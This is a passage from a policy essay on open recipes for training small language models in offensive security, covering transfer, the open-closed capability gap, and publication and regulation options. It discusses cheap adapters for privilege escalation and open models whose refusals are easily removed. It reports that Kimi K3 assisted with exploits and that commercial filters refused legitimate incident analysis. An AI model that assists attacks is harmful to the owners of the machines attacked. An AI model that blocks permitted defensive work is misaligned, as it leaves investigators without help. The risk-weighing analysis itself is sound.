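The Linux recipe differs in that its training tasks are themselves attacks, so the model doesn't need to generalize to gain a harmful skill. However, the model must already have an account on the machine, which limits what it can do alone.

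### When cheap training replaces transfer

Weak transfer is less reassuring when training is cheap. The Linux model usually failed on Docker, the one family its researchers withheld from training. Anyone who wants a model that succeeds there could write an eleventh generator of practice machines that covers Docker and train again.

Normann and colleagues describe how easily this could scale, although they have defensive uses in mind. Their training leaves the base model unchanged and stores the new skill in an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Each new field can have its own adapter, and one copy of the base model can serve them all. They suggest crash reproduction and patch checking for new adapters. If each adapter cost $121 to train, a hundred would cost about $12,000.

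Transfer would still save an attacker a lot of work. Without it, someone has to write a generator and an oracle for each family of weakness, which takes expertise and probably costs more than the chips. An agent facing a real machine also has to work out which family of weakness is present before it can use the right adapter, and a collection of narrow specialists doesn't solve that problem. Unknown flaws are harder still, because nobody can write practice machines for a weakness they haven't thought of. Cheap recipes can therefore cover a catalogue of documented weaknesses without transfer, but general offensive skill would require transfer.

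The base model can also supply abilities that the training doesn't, as Gemma did on Docker. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the open model that served as teacher, succeeded on 99.2% of all benchmark attempts. The recipe therefore took a skill that an open model already had and reproduced most of it in a model about one-twentieth the size.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the offensive skill that anyone can download comes from large general models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A month before the July estimate, AISI official Andrew Strait had put it at perhaps five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier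 models*).

AISI's estimate from May that the length of security tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months gives a sense of what such a lag means. A model that trails by *m* months would complete tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(m / 4.7)

which is 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. The older gap of six to ten months corresponds to factors of 2.4 to 4.4. On this rough reckoning, open models went from handling tasks about a quarter to two-fifths as long as the best closed models could to tasks about a third to a half as long. The calculation assumes a steady trend, and the strongest closed models had already risen above it.

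AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly evaluated a newer model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks and set a new record for open-weight models, but it remained far behind the leading American models. The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, and K3 did not complete the hardest levels.

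The average is close to the 75.5% mean of the three closed models in Xiaomi's tests, where Pro scored 47.9%. A model that trails by four to seven months across many tasks can therefore trail by much more in exploit development, the skill that matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders.

### Why the lag is poor evidence about recipes

The order of events doesn't fit well with the idea that open recipes are shrinking the gap. Xiaomi published after AISI made its July estimate, as did Normann and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as the teacher for OpenAegis, so in that case an open model helped produce the recipe. But older recipes such as CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero existed in 2025, and the developers of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro could have used them. Yang and colleagues note that the developers of leading open-weight models don't publish reproducible methods for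 their security training, so outsiders can't tell whether they used these recipes.

The size of the security gap points to a simpler cause, better general training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, also after two years of narrowing. If open models are about as far behind in security as in everything else, better general training could account for the security results, as Carlini and colleagues believe it does for Mythos Preview. If security recipes had a specific effect, the security gap would close faster than the general one.

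The measure is also imprecise. The ranges for 2025 and 2026 overlap between six and seven months, so part of the narrowing may be noise. AISI counts from release dates, so open models look closer than they are when a company holds back a finished closed model for safety tests. Recipes may still have contributed to the narrowing. Testing that would require comparing open models trained with and without a published recipe, so the recipe would have to be open.

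### The case for publishing

Defenders need tools they control, because an agent that tests a company's machines reads passwords, configuration files and logs. Normann and colleagues point out that an outside provider could store or leak this data, and that it could later be extracted from a model if the provider trains on it. A small model on the company's own hardware avoids these risks and is cheap enough to run constantly. Their model cost about $0.002 per successful escalation, compared with $0.18 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the savings cover the cost of training after roughly 700 successes.

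Closed models can also refuse the people they are meant to help. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that commercial safety filters blocked Hugging Face from analysing real attack material after its break-in because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company in the middle of an incident may not have time to apply for an exemption.

The scientific argument for publishing recipes is at least as strong. Outsiders can check whether OpenAegis was trained on its test bugs only because Yang and colleagues released the training tasks. Anyone can now repeat the Linux experiment with a different family withheld, but no outsider can do this with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.3-Codex. If researchers kept their recipes private, only companies with a commercial interest in the answer could study how far security training generalizes. Yang and colleagues also write that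 publishing the method makes the limits of such models easier to audit.

Supporters can add that keeping a recipe private achieves little when a stronger open model already exists, as with the Linux teacher, or when a company sells similar tasks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions more general benefits of open models, which users can adapt to their needs and collaborate on more easily.

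AI can help defenders on a large scale. Normann and colleagues cite a Mozilla report that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, and that AI agents found most of the bugs. Mozilla worked with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, so the example supports giving defenders strong tools but is little evidence on whether those tools should be open.

### The case for holding back

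A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can watch for misuse, cut off accounts and tighten the filters. Nobody can do this for a published model that others have downloaded, and the model can't be recalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that open models are much cheaper to run, that their safeguards are easy to bypass, and that defenders therefore have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. In the joint evaluation, K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations when asked, with no need to bypass its safeguards.

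The low cost that helps defenders helps attackers more in one respect, because a low price matters most to someone who expects to fail often. An attacker can try thousands of machines and profit from the few that are compromised, while a defender has to secure every one. At $0.002 per success, a dollar pays for about 470 escalations on the benchmark, compared with about six at Claude Opus 4.7's price. Each success would cost more on real machines, since every benchmark machine has a weakness and most real ones have no such obvious flaw.

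A recipe can also become more dangerous after release, even if it doesn't change, because a larger model can gain more from the same training, as the largest one did from the CTF-Dojo recordings. Tasks that make a 9B model slightly better at crashing programs today might help a much larger open model write working exploits next year. People who judge a release by the model that comes with it will tend to underestimate this risk.

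The argument that local models help defenders also has a gap. Normann and colleagues show that their model can break into machines, but they don't measure whether it helps anyone secure them. As a safeguard, every scenario uses a documented weakness, which limits what the release adds to public knowledge. They also ran all experiments in isolated containers, which protected outsiders during the research but doesn't affect what users do with the model afterwards.

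Publishing a recipe that teaches small models to reproduce old memory errors seems to bring more scientific benefit than added risk, because the known transfer is limited and the source material is public. The case for withholding is stronger for tasks that reward working exploits and for the weights of models that can already carry out such exploits. The case for publishing the memory-error recipe would weaken if an experiment showed that crash rewards alone improve exploit development in a large model.

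### Publishing the checks without the tasks

One compromise is to publish the oracle and keep the training tasks private. An oracle alone gives an attacker almost no help, and other researchers could still study how it fails, as Lee and colleagues did with the differential check.

But outsiders need the tasks to check whether the training and test bugs overlap. Keeping the tasks private would also only delay the spread of offensive capability. Yang and colleagues describe how to rebuild such tasks from public records, starting from a catalogued vulnerability and the change that fixed it. A competent team with a capable model could automate much of this.

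Publishing the list of bugs but withholding the ready-made environments would be better. The list reveals little because the identifiers are already public, and it is enough to check for overlap and to split the data by project or bug class. Withholding the environments would cause the longest delay for exploit tasks, whose environments take the most expertise to build and where a delay is most useful.

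### Testing for transfer before release

Before publishing a recipe, developers could measure how much training with it improves a model's performance on exploit development and logic bugs. They could treat a large gain as a reason to withhold the security tasks.

This rule would favour release if developers applied it with small tests, which often miss a real improvement. Suppose training raised the success rate on a withheld family from zero to 5%. Ten attempts would then produce no successes 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a developer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the Linux model's running costs, 59 attempts would be so cheap that developers have little reason to stop at ten.

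Given the evidence on model size and cheap retraining, the test should also use the strongest model available to the developer and include some extra training on the withheld skill. If the original model needs $100 of training to become reliable at Docker attacks and the released one needs $20, a transfer test without extra training might find almost no difference between them, even though the release has made those attacks five times cheaper to learn.

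No developer can test a recipe on every model that others will apply it to. A result from today's largest open model would still be useful for about as long as that model remains one of the largest, after which someone would have to repeat the test.

### Vetted access

Yang and colleagues warn in a note attached to OpenAegis that the model carries risks and that its users "should be verified on intended usage", but they don't specify who should verify them. Checking users works well when they reach a model through its owner's computers, because the owner can withdraw access. When the weights can be downloaded, a single approved user can defeat the checks by passing on a copy.

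Vetting can still give defenders a head start, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did for the companies that received Mythos Preview early. If open models trail by four to seven months, the head start can last roughly that long before anyone can download a similar model. Judging by K3, it is probably longer for exploit development. Defenders benefit only if they find and install fixes in that time, which is easier for a browser maker than for a factory with old equipment.

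The same approach could apply to training tasks. Xiaomi could have published its 6,000 coding, office and design tasks freely and given the 1,000 security tasks to researchers who applied for access. The security tasks could still leak, but a partial leak of old memory bugs is less serious than a leak of strong weights. The restriction would most hurt independent researchers and people at little-known institutions, who benefit most from open publication and find it hardest to prove they are trustworthy.

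### Legal duties

Governments could require developers to test models before releasing their weights, to publish the results, or to withhold models that exceed a certain level of offensive skill. These rules suit the companies behind models like K3, because there are few of them and they have the staff to comply, but they work badly for recipes. A law that applied to training runs costing over $1 million would cover the reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's Pro but miss the $0.9 million run for Flash, the security share of either run, and the $121 Linux model. Lowering the threshold enough to include the Linux model would also cover ordinary university projects.

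A regulatory threshold based on measured skill would be more accurate than one based on cost, but it would have the same flaws as the tests. The Linux model has a higher headline score than Gemma but does worse on the withheld bug family, so a regulator's judgment of which model is more capable would depend on which result they used.

Requiring developers to build refusals into open-weight models would do little, since users can remove them. Requiring developers to report test results before release would be more useful after users modify a model, because defenders would still have a warning, even if the requirement stopped nobody. Both requirements are limited by borders, since a rule in one country doesn't prevent downloads from another, and two of the three recipes came from China and one from Austria. The rapid progress of open models also makes rules hard to write. Figueiredo reports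 that this progress could complicate how regulators and companies respond to AI-powered attacks, at a time when financial regulators were already asking for more information about frontier AI.

Regulating sellers of training environments is an easier place to start. A company like Bugcrowd knows its customers, delivers to them directly and can stop doing so. Lawmakers could require such sellers to verify who is buying exploit environments without restricting what researchers publish. A developer with money and bad intentions could then no longer buy the environments, but could still build the same tasks more slowly from public records.
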